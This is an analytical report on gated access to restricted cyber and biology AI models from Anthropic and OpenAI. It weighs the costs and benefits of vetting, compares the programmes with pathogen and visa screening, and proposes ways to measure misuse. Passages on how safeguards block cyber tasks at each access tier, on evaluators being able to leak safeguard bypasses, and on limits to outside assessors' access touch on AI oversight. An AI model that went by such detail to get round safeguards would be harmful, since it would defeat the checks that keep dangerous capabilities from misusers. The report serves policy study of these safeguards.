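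Anthropic applies a similar idea to firms that do security work for clients. In what it calls a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude, and the client gets only finished work that the staff have reviewed. In a constrained product, clients use a defensive tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic requires data retention for these products. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for firms that want to use Daybreak for their clients.

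The main advantage of a managed service is that far fewer people have direct access to the model. Suppose a testing firm has 20 staff and serves 50 clients, each with ten engineers who would otherwise use the model themselves. A managed service limits direct access to the 20 staff, instead of 520 people. If one person in 1,000 would misuse the model, the chance that at least one person with direct access would do so falls from about 41% to 2%.

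The firm's access then becomes more valuable to a thief, and the developer depends on how well the firm protects it. Before approving a managed service, Anthropic asks for a security contact and the name of the company officer who signs off. These requirements give Anthropic someone to call and someone to hold responsible, but they don't test the firm's security. The data-labelling vendors had a similar position of trust in April, and Anthropic learned about the problem there from an outsider.

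## What does vetting cost legitimate research?

Vetting mostly burdens honest applicants, because nearly everyone who applies is honest. Developers wrongly refuse some of them, and the rest still have to wait, fill in forms and sometimes pay for extra security. No one appears to have measured these burdens for gated AI models. The best numbers come from two older American controls, one on dangerous pathogens and one on visiting scientists.

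### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

In 2010, Dias and colleagues published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on whether laws passed in 2001 and 2002 had damaged American research on anthrax and Ebola. The laws created the FBI checks on laboratory staff and set rules for storing, recording and shipping pathogens. The researchers counted papers published before and after 2002, excluding those the rules would not have affected, such as review articles, and compared the counts with research funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia but isn't a select agent.

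After 2002, scientists published more papers, newcomers joined the field and more institutions took part, but each paper cost much more. The paper counts below come from *Pathogen Security*, a 2015 review, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, compared with before | Same, after allowing for the control |
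|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

The cost of an anthrax paper rose from about $59,000 to about $333,000. The control also became more expensive, so something besides the select-agent laws was probably pushing up costs. However, Moseman reported in *Study*, a news article about these findings, that the control's figures had stayed the same. If so, the larger multiples would need no adjustment.

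Stephen Morse offered several other explanations in the 2015 review. He had a stake in the answer, since he worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the select-agent program, and had co-chaired the committee behind the original rules. But his objections are reasonable. The study didn't account for the kind of research scientists were doing, or for the rising cost of laboratory animals and of animal experiments in high containment. Universities had also begun to expect scientists to pay more of their own salaries from grants. The control should account for the salary change, which presumably affected most of biology, but not for the cost of keeping infected primates in high containment.

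Funding also rose after the attacks of 2001, and a field that suddenly has more money may spend much of it on buildings and equipment before any papers appear. The laws applied to both anthrax and Ebola, but the cost per paper rose far more for anthrax. This could be because Ebola laboratories already had heavy security, but it also suggests that the laws were only part of the cause. The laws probably did make research more expensive, though the fivefold figure looks more like an upper limit on their effect than a best guess.

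#### How much of the cost came from vetting people?

Even a perfect estimate of the laws' burden on research would overstate the burden of vetting, because the laws also required record-keeping and physical security. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that the scientists she interviewed all complained of paperwork. They had to record precise volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Some said their work took twice as long, and others had spent research money on cameras, guards and walls. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had paid for required security upgrades out of research funds.

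Scientists seem to have minded the background screening much less. In a later survey reported in *Pathogen Security*, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate select agents, and respondents considered the FBI's screening the most effective part of the rules. But the survey reached only people still working in the field, and those who had left in frustration might have answered differently. More than one prominent scientist had publicly abandoned select-agent research when the laws came in.

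Vetting can still take a long time. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, told Grant that she waited about a month in 1998 for clearance to enter its most secure laboratories. By 2010, background checks and psychological and medical tests meant a new arrival needed six to nine months to enter even the laboratories one level below. This is one scientist's estimate from a laboratory where the Army adds its own rules, so it is weak evidence of the wait at an ordinary university.

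#### Collaboration with other laboratories

American scientists published fewer anthrax papers with foreign co-authors after 2002, but their international work on Ebola did not decline. Even the anthrax decline may not be due to the access laws, because it occurred in research that did not involve live, dangerous anthrax, and the laws affected that research least.

Counting co-authors can also miss delays, because a paper published two years late with the same co-authors would count the same as one published on time. Most of the scientists whom Dias and colleagues interviewed saw more collaboration than before but found it slower and more tedious, especially when they needed to exchange samples with foreign partners. Hensley had spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany. The sample had been taken from an American soldier who died of the infection.

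### Waiting for a visa

The US government also runs a security check called Visas Mantis on some foreign students and scientists, to find visitors who might illegally take sensitive technology home. A consular officer requests the check when an applicant's background or plans involve a technology on a government list.

GAO's *Border Security* (2004) examined a random sample of 71 of the 2,888 science visa cases that consulates sent to Washington between April and June 2003. The check took 67 days on average, and four cases were still open that December. The FBI cleared more than half of the cases on the day it started them, but took more than 100 days on some others. The State Department then usually took at least two weeks to tell the consulate. Some requests never reached the FBI because they were in the wrong format. About 700 requests from Beijing went missing that autumn, and officials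 took around a month to notice.

By November 2004 the average check took about 15 days, according to GAO's *Border Security* (2005). The State Department had assigned five employees to work only on these cases and had built an electronic system to track them. Other agencies agreed to reply within ten working days instead of 15. In February 2005 the government also let students keep a clearance for up to four years instead of one, which the State Department expected to halve the number of checks.

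Part of the improvement came from the State Department's decision in July 2004 to stop waiting for FBI clearance, though it kept sending the bureau applicants' details. Clearance had taken about 29 days on average, and the FBI's answers could take another six days to reach the department. The change released about 1,000 cases that the FBI had on hold, some for a very long time. Better administration clearly helped too, but the government also accepted a somewhat weaker check, and GAO reported no test of whether this let in anyone the FBI would have stopped.

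Consulates requested about 20,000 checks in 2004, and fewer than 2% of checks ended in refusal, or fewer than 400 a year. At an average of 67 days, applicants would together have waited at least nine years for each person refused. At 15 days, they would have waited at least two. (Refusals weren't the only benefit, since agencies also used the information to keep track of visitors they had approved.)

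GAO measured how long visa applicants waited but did not try to measure the harm to research. Scientific organisations described postponed projects, unfilled jobs and missed conferences. NASA officials in Moscow said they spent up to 20% of their time on visa problems. Some delays also hurt security by making it harder for scientists from the former Soviet Union to attend American-sponsored meetings on stopping the spread of weapons.

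### How long AI applicants wait

Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. The company does not appear to have published how long applicants actually wait.

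Delay can take as many total days of access from honest applicants as refusal does, because it affects all of them. In the earlier worked example, a developer wrongly refused about 500 of 9,990 honest applicants. If each of the 500 lost a year of access, they would lose about 182,500 days in total. The table shows the total days of access honest applicants would lose if they all had to wait.

| Wait for each applicant | Total for 9,990 honest applicants |
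|---|---|
| 2 days (the Defense Access target) | About 20,000 days |
| 14 days (the Red Team target) | About 140,000 days |
| 67 days (the visa check in 2003) | About 670,000 days |

If a day without access harms everyone equally, a two-week queue would therefore do about three-quarters as much harm as all the wrongful refusals. To reduce the harm from waiting, Anthropic gives higher-tier applicants access to a lower tier, if they qualify for it, while it reviews the rest of their application.

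Anthropic warns that even approved users may face refusals and blocks on work that their tier allows, because it is still refining its filters. It gives no figure for how often this happens. A tester who waits a month for approval and is then blocked during an authorised test may reasonably doubt that applying was worth the effort.

#### Applicants the rules leave out

Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester can't use Mythos for the central part of the job. Setting up a one-person company won't help unless it earns an accreditation or similar credential, because a firm without one needs at least two certified testers.

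Anthropic's guidance doesn't list grounds for refusal beyond the few considerations the company named in October, such as the risk of diversion, and meeting the evidence requirements doesn't guarantee approval. Rejected applicants can reapply after a week, but that helps much less if they don't know what went wrong.

### Access for biologists

OpenAI expects institutions that apply for GPT-Rosalind to do research with a public benefit. It also expects them to give access only to people with an approved need, withdraw access promptly and protect their systems against stolen accounts. A large drug company already employs people to do most of this access and security work, but a four-person start-up would have to take a scientist away from research to do it.

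University laboratories in the United States apply for GPT-Rosalind through the Rosalind Academic Plan. The plan offers free seats but no API access, so a laboratory can't build the model into its own research software. OpenAI's enterprise privacy and security terms don't apply automatically either. If the university already has an enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the laboratory applies through that instead. OpenAI also sponsors GPT-Rosalind access for defensive biology projects, such as disease surveillance, and invites academics to apply.

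#### Researchers outside the United States

The Academic Plan does not cover foreign universities. A laboratory in Paris, for example, would need to belong to an organisation with a business or enterprise agreement. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many foreign institutions it has approved. Foreign researchers also risk losing access through no fault of their own, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

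OpenAI already vets academics abroad for a different programme, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which offers free access to general models. It is open to faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have published in an eligible field within the past three years. They must verify their affiliation, and OpenAI admits only selected institutions with a high level of research activity. The programme began with 10,000 researchers in the summer of 2026, including some at the École normale supérieure in Paris, and OpenAI plans to reach 100,000 through 2027.

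Difficulty confirming where foreign scientists work therefore can't fully explain why the Academic Plan is limited to the United States. But for a biology model, OpenAI would want to know how a university oversees dangerous experiments, besides proof of employment, and it may not yet be able to judge the rules of dozens of countries. If so, it could start with a few countries whose rules it understands.

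#### Researchers without an institution

Neither of the main routes to GPT-Rosalind seems to be open to an unaffiliated biologist. Independent security researchers have Defense Access and Daybreak Blue, perhaps because many respected people in their field work alone. Excluding individuals may do less harm to research in biology, since dangerous biology usually requires a laboratory, but computational biologists can do useful work with public data and a laptop.

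Institutional requirements also sometimes apply where the risk is much lower. OpenAI offers non-profits and people affiliated with a university or other research organisation up to $1,000 of credit for publicly available models, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. An independent researcher can buy the same access, so the loss is small. Nobody has counted the capable researchers who lack the required affiliation.

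### Outside safety evaluators

People who test whether a model is dangerous often have to provoke the behaviour that a developer's filters are designed to detect, so an honest safety researcher can look like someone misusing the model. In its grant programme, OpenAI tells safety researchers that its usage policies still apply to them, and that they should appeal if they think it has warned or suspended them by mistake.

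Developers invite some organisations to test models before release but usually restrict their access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, surveyed company and evaluator reports and found that many evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send the model requests and read its answers but not examine its internal workings or retrain it. The paper also describes grey-box access, which allows some retraining and a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access, which opens up nearly everything.

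Outside evaluators also had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they can rarely design new ones or work out why a test failed. This makes them more likely to miss a dangerous capability, and a developer that doesn't know about the capability may release the model to everyone instead of restricting access.

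Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access has risks. An evaluator could leak a way around the safeguards, pass trade secrets to a competitor or, in an extreme case, use a model without safeguards for a cyberattack. Supervising evaluators also takes up the developer's staff time. They argue that companies can probably manage these risks with temporary accounts, logs and tools that let evaluators study a model without holding a copy. Other industries use similar methods, but the argument does not test whether they would work for AI models.

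Some evaluators have since had more access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. In return, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR disclosed these terms at the top of its post, which helps readers judge the findings, but they still can't tell whether OpenAI asked METR to remove anything.

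#### The dispute over embedded assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Critics told NPR that the programme fell well short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

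Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that each of the four organisations assessing OpenAI had a very narrow remit and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

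OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can seek an official statement on anything they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

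Better vetting wouldn't settle this dispute, because OpenAI had already chosen the assessors. It has an understandable reason to keep outsiders away from internal messages, which probably contain commercial secrets and private remarks about colleagues. But Von Arx makes a strong point about employees. An assessor who studies only the systems on an agreed list and talks only to approved staff is less likely to hear about a problem the company has overlooked or would rather not discuss.

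### Privacy

Identity checks require applicants to submit information they can't easily replace if it leaks, such as a scan of their face. A record linking a passport to an account used for security research would also be useful to a criminal or a hostile government. Some honest researchers publish under pseudonyms to avoid these risks, and they may prefer to go without the model.

Anthropic addresses many of these worries in its explanation of the check. Its contractor, Persona, encrypts the documents and selfies and stores them on Persona's systems. Anthropic can view them there, for instance to decide an appeal, but doesn't copy them. Anthropic doesn't train models on the data or share it for marketing, and Persona must delete it within limits Anthropic sets.

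These precautions are sensible but leave some risk. Persona could be breached, and Anthropic will disclose data when a valid legal process requires it. The explanation doesn't give the retention period. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm people's identities, but its contract also lets Persona use the data to improve fraud prevention, which is a slightly wider purpose.

Researchers can lose privacy even after the identity check. Under the free programme for academics, OpenAI may study how researchers use their accounts and combine this with public information about them. It promises to publish only aggregate results and, by default, not to train models on the data, but a scientist with an unpublished idea may still hesitate to use the programme.

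There are no published figures on how many applicants stop at the identity check or why, so the harm to privacy is plausible but unmeasured.

### How often do developers refuse the wrong people?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how often it wrongly refuses applicants for its gated models, or even what share of applications it refuses. Anthropic warned in July that it would occasionally turn down eligible applicants, but "occasionally" could mean one in 20 or one in 1,000.

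The National Research Council's 2009 figures for select agents provide a rough comparison. Of 31,349 applications, 192 were refused, and 22 of those refusals were overturned on appeal. Mistaken refusals were therefore at least 11% of refusals, but only 0.07% of applications. Both percentages are minimums, because not everyone appealed and an appeal could correct only factual errors. Since the two percentages differ so much, a developer that publishes an error rate should say whether it is a share of refusals or of all applications.

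To estimate how often it wrongly refuses researchers, a developer could have a second team re-examine 100 randomly chosen refusals without seeing the original decisions. If the second team disagreed with 20 of the refusals, the developer could be fairly confident that between 13% and 29% of all its refusals were wrong by that team's standards. Successful reapplications would be a poor measure of wrongful refusals, since many people presumably succeed the second time because they send better evidence.

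## When access is restricted, does misuse fall?

Denying access to someone who would misuse a model reduces harm only if that person can't do the same damage with another tool. A refused applicant can still use the developer's public models, try a rival company, or download an open-weight model.

### What a refused applicant can use instead

The developer's public models are a poor substitute for vetted access as long as their safeguards hold. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a test of 50 cyber tasks. For ordinary users, the safeguards stopped every task at the first prompt. They stopped 46 tasks at the Defense Access tier and none at Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. So on this test, an attacker wrongly approved for Defense Access would gain little,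 while one wrongly approved for Red Team Access would get the model's full capability. Safeguards can fail, as Amazon's researchers found with Fable in June, but a refused applicant would first have to find a way around them.

A rival company's restricted model is a closer substitute. In spring 2026, both Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest improvements that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen in long simulated attacks. A misuser can apply to both companies. If each application has a 20% chance of approval and the two decisions are independent, the chance of at least one approval is 36%.

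Downloadable models are the hardest substitute to control, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the files. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Kimi model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences than earlier ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted users in June.

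The table compares that result with other estimates of how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

| Evaluation | Downloadable model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models on a cyber index | 6–7 months |
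| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months, counting from the release of the weights |

The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its December result suggests the lag has stayed about the same since.

The lag also depends on the task. NIST, the US standards agency, tested the earlier Kimi K3 on writing exploits. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome in 41 samples, while the most capable cyber models achieved it in 20 on average. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to complete AISI's hardest cyber range. By then OpenAI's newer models could do more. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models solved a range that GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved, with their cyber safeguards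 switched off for the test. Restricting the newest models therefore still denies attackers some capabilities, but probably not for long. None of these evaluations covers biology, where the lag could be quite different.

### Why the benefit is best counted in months

Once a downloadable model is just as capable, refusing someone access to the restricted one no longer prevents much. A simple estimate of the benefit is:

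Harm prevented = m × e × g

Here m is the number of misusers kept out, e is the extra harm each would do per month with the restricted model instead of the best alternative, and g is the number of months until the alternative matches it.

The check in the earlier worked example caught eight misusers. If each would have carried out one extra break-in a month, the check would prevent 40 break-ins with a five-month lag, but only 16 with a two-month lag. A developer can improve m through better vetting, but g depends mostly on what its competitors release.

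The formula assumes that a missed month is gone for good. If the eight misusers simply carry out the same break-ins five months later, the gate has only postponed the harm, unless their targets have become more secure in the meantime. What defenders do with the time therefore matters as much as how long the delay lasts. (A developer that restricts each new model in turn can keep misusers about five months behind indefinitely, which helps only if defenders stay ahead of them.)

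Slow vetting also shortens defenders' head start. A defender who waits two weeks for approval loses about 9% of a five-month head start, and one who waits a month loses 20%. Anthropic opened Mythos to ordinary applicants on October 6. Even a security team approved that day had only about four to eight weeks before anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos 5, though the team received the newer Mythos 5.1, which may still have been ahead of the downloadable model.

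When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it forecast that other models might commonly match Mythos on cyber tasks in six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. On AISI's ranges, matching Mythos took about five months.

### What Project Glasswing fixed in the time it had

Project Glasswing is the best test of what defenders do with a head start, because its stated purpose was to give them time. It began on April 7, and according to AISI's comparison, the head start over people using downloadable models had ended by November, about seven months later. It may have ended a little sooner for Mythos Preview, which was older than the Mythos 5 model AISI used.

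#### Flaws in the partners' own software

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in roughly the first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's result is especially useful because it counts repairs and includes a comparison with a weaker model.

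By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic based the total on a survey that only some partners answered, and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. The count includes verified flaws whether or not they were repaired. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can't work out the number of repairs because partners often fix their own products without announcing it.

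#### Flaws in open-source software

Open-source software is easier to check because Anthropic publishes a running tally of the vulnerabilities it finds there. The May figures below come from that month's update and from a security mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

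| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Most candidate flaws have not been checked. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 flaws to maintainers after this review, and it said it lacked the capacity to report many that it knew were real. It sent another 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for this.

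When a comparable model became downloadable, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known patch. Some of those reports were probably wrong or trivial, but a patch only protects people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have.

Critics think the results are poor. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained after the May figures that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the number of fixes at only 217, up by 15 since early September. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its figure comes from Anthropic's records. A broader count gives 629 fixes. KIberblick explains that the 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's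 detailed ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix. The broader count rose by 208 over the same two months, but Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates in that time.

VulnCheck is more persuasive on the quality of the reports. An earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), examined flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

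The shortage of people to check and repair code seems to have mattered more than the shortage of time. In May a severe flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over three times as many as the open-source project had patched by November. A longer head start would therefore help open-source software only if its maintainers also got more support. Anthropic took a step towards this in August, when it announced $35 million in credits for open-source security.

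#### Help to defenders is not the same as attacks prevented

All these figures measure how much defenders were helped, not how many attacks were prevented. They also don't measure the benefit of restricting access, because Mozilla and Cloudflare could have found the same flaws if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. Restricting access helped only if it kept attackers from finding those flaws first.

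In the one prevented crime Anthropic reported, Mythos Preview helped staff at a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The bank benefited from having the model, but this doesn't show that withholding it from anyone else stopped an attack.

OpenAI offers less to assess. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), it named early participants in its programme, including several large banks, and committed $10 million in credits to security teams, but it did not promise a public count of flaws fixed.

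### What is known about misuse by vetted users

Real attacks would be more direct evidence. By November, VulnCheck had identified 442 published flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic, and attackers were known to have exploited two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that most of the flaws are of little use to attackers. It could also mean that maintainers fixed the important ones in time, or that nobody has noticed the other attacks. It is hard to choose between these explanations without knowing how often attackers exploit similar flaws found by other means. The count also doesn't show whether the attackers used AI.

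There is very little evidence about vetted users. In September, Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos in the cyber cases it studied. Mythos is reserved for approved users, but anyone can buy Fable, which has heavy blocks. Because the result was the same for both models, it is weaker evidence for vetting than if it had applied only to Mythos. The blocks, the vetting, or Anthropic's failure to notice some misuse could each explain it.

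Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their programmes in some detail, but those descriptions don't include the figures needed to tell whether vetted users misuse models less than other people:

- the number of applicants approved and refused at each tier
- the number of approved accounts suspended or removed for misuse
- the number of approved accounts that someone else was found using
- the rate of misuse among vetted accounts, compared with ordinary accounts that do similar work.

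Anthropic can withdraw access at any time, so the lack of a published count doesn't mean that nobody has lost it.

Comparing misuse by vetted and ordinary accounts could easily mislead. Monitoring software will probably flag penetration testers more often than web designers, because their work looks like an attack. But the rules permit testers to do more, so a smaller share of their flags will turn out to be violations. Filters may also stop ordinary users who try to misuse a model. A fair comparison would count attempts at the same act in both groups, such as breaking into a system without the owner's permission, whether or not they succeeded.

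### Why years without an attack prove little

The select-agent rules have been running far longer than any AI programme, but attacks by laboratory workers were already very rare when the FBI's checks began in 2003. Even if no screened worker has carried out an attack since then, that would prove very little about whether the checks work.

Suppose that without screening there would be one attack every 25 years on average. The chance of 23 years with no attacks would be e^(−23/25), or about 40%. If screening halved the rate, the chance would be 63%, and if it prevented every attack, 100%. Seeing no attacks is therefore only 2.5 times as likely if screening is perfect as if it is useless. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now think there is a 71% chance that screening is perfect and a 29% chance that it is useless.

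By the rule of three, it would take about 75 years without an attack to conclude with the usual 95% confidence that attacks had become less frequent than they were originally. Even then, better laboratory security or a change in who wants to use pathogens might explain the decline, rather than restricted access.

AI developers will have the same problem with biological attacks, and their programmes are less than a year old. Computer crime is much more common, so they should be able to measure misuse of cyber models sooner if they collect the right data.

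### How developers could measure misuse

#### Staggered entry

A developer could approve a group of applicants and then give them access at different times, in random order. Until everyone has access, those still waiting show what would have happened without it. Anthropic already has a queue for Red Team Access, so randomizing the order would not lengthen the average wait.

Comparing organisations admitted early with those still waiting would work well for measuring benefits. If the early entrants fixed many more flaws, access to the model would be the likely reason. But the developer would learn almost nothing about misuse from this comparison. Suppose a programme approves 1,000 organisations and makes half of them wait an extra two months. If one in 1,000 would misuse access each year, the expected difference between the groups is less than a tenth of one case.

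To study misuse this way, a developer needs a setting where misuse is common, such as ordinary sign-ups. It could require identity documents from a random half of new accounts and count how many accounts in each half it later bans for fraud. If each half had 100,000 accounts and 1% were fraudulent without the check, a check that stopped half of all fraud would leave about 500 fraudulent accounts instead of 1,000, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But a fraudster asked for a passport could sign up again and land in the other half. That would make the check look more effective than it is, so the developer would need to link accounts run by the same people.

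#### Applicants just above and below the line

Another option is to compare applicants who barely qualify with those who barely miss. To qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier, a small testing firm without an accreditation must have been registered for at least a year. A firm registered 13 months ago is probably much like one registered 11 months ago, so any large difference in what they do next is probably due to the access.

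Refused firms can keep using the general models, so Anthropic could see whether they later attempted prohibited work there, but not what they did with Kimi. The comparison would also have to allow for firms that reapply once they are a year old, and for reviewers who refuse a firm that meets every listed requirement. As with staggered entry, misuse would be rare on both sides of the age cutoff. The method is better suited to measuring how much useful work refused firms lose, which would help a developer decide whether to lower the age requirement to six months.

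OpenAI doesn't publish a comparable cutoff for Daybreak Red, so only OpenAI could run this study there, and only if its reviewers score applications.

#### Independent audits of logs

An audit would come closest to measuring misuse itself. Outside auditors would read a sample of sessions from vetted and ordinary accounts, without knowing which type of account each session came from, and judge them all by the same definition of misuse.

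A purely random sample would be inefficient. If one account in 1,000 is misused, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no misused accounts. Auditors would do better to read every session that monitoring software has flagged as serious, then add a random sample of the rest to estimate how much misuse the software misses. That estimate would be rough. If a programme has 10,000 accounts and the auditors find no misuse in 1,000 unflagged ones, the 95% upper bound, by the rule of three, is still nearly 30 misused accounts among those without flags.

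The audit would not cover customers exempt from data retention unless they agreed to share their own records. Other customers may object to outsiders reading their sessions. Auditors could work on the developer's systems under a confidentiality agreement and publish only totals.

Logs alone often can't show whether an attack was authorised. Auditors could pick 100 penetration tests at random from the logs of Red Team customers and ask each customer for the system owner's written permission, dated before the test. This would probably take a small team a few weeks, and it would check one of the most important promises that Anthropic now accepts on trust. If all 100 tests had genuine permission, the share of unauthorised tests would probably be below 3%. Anthropic could investigate any tests without permission.
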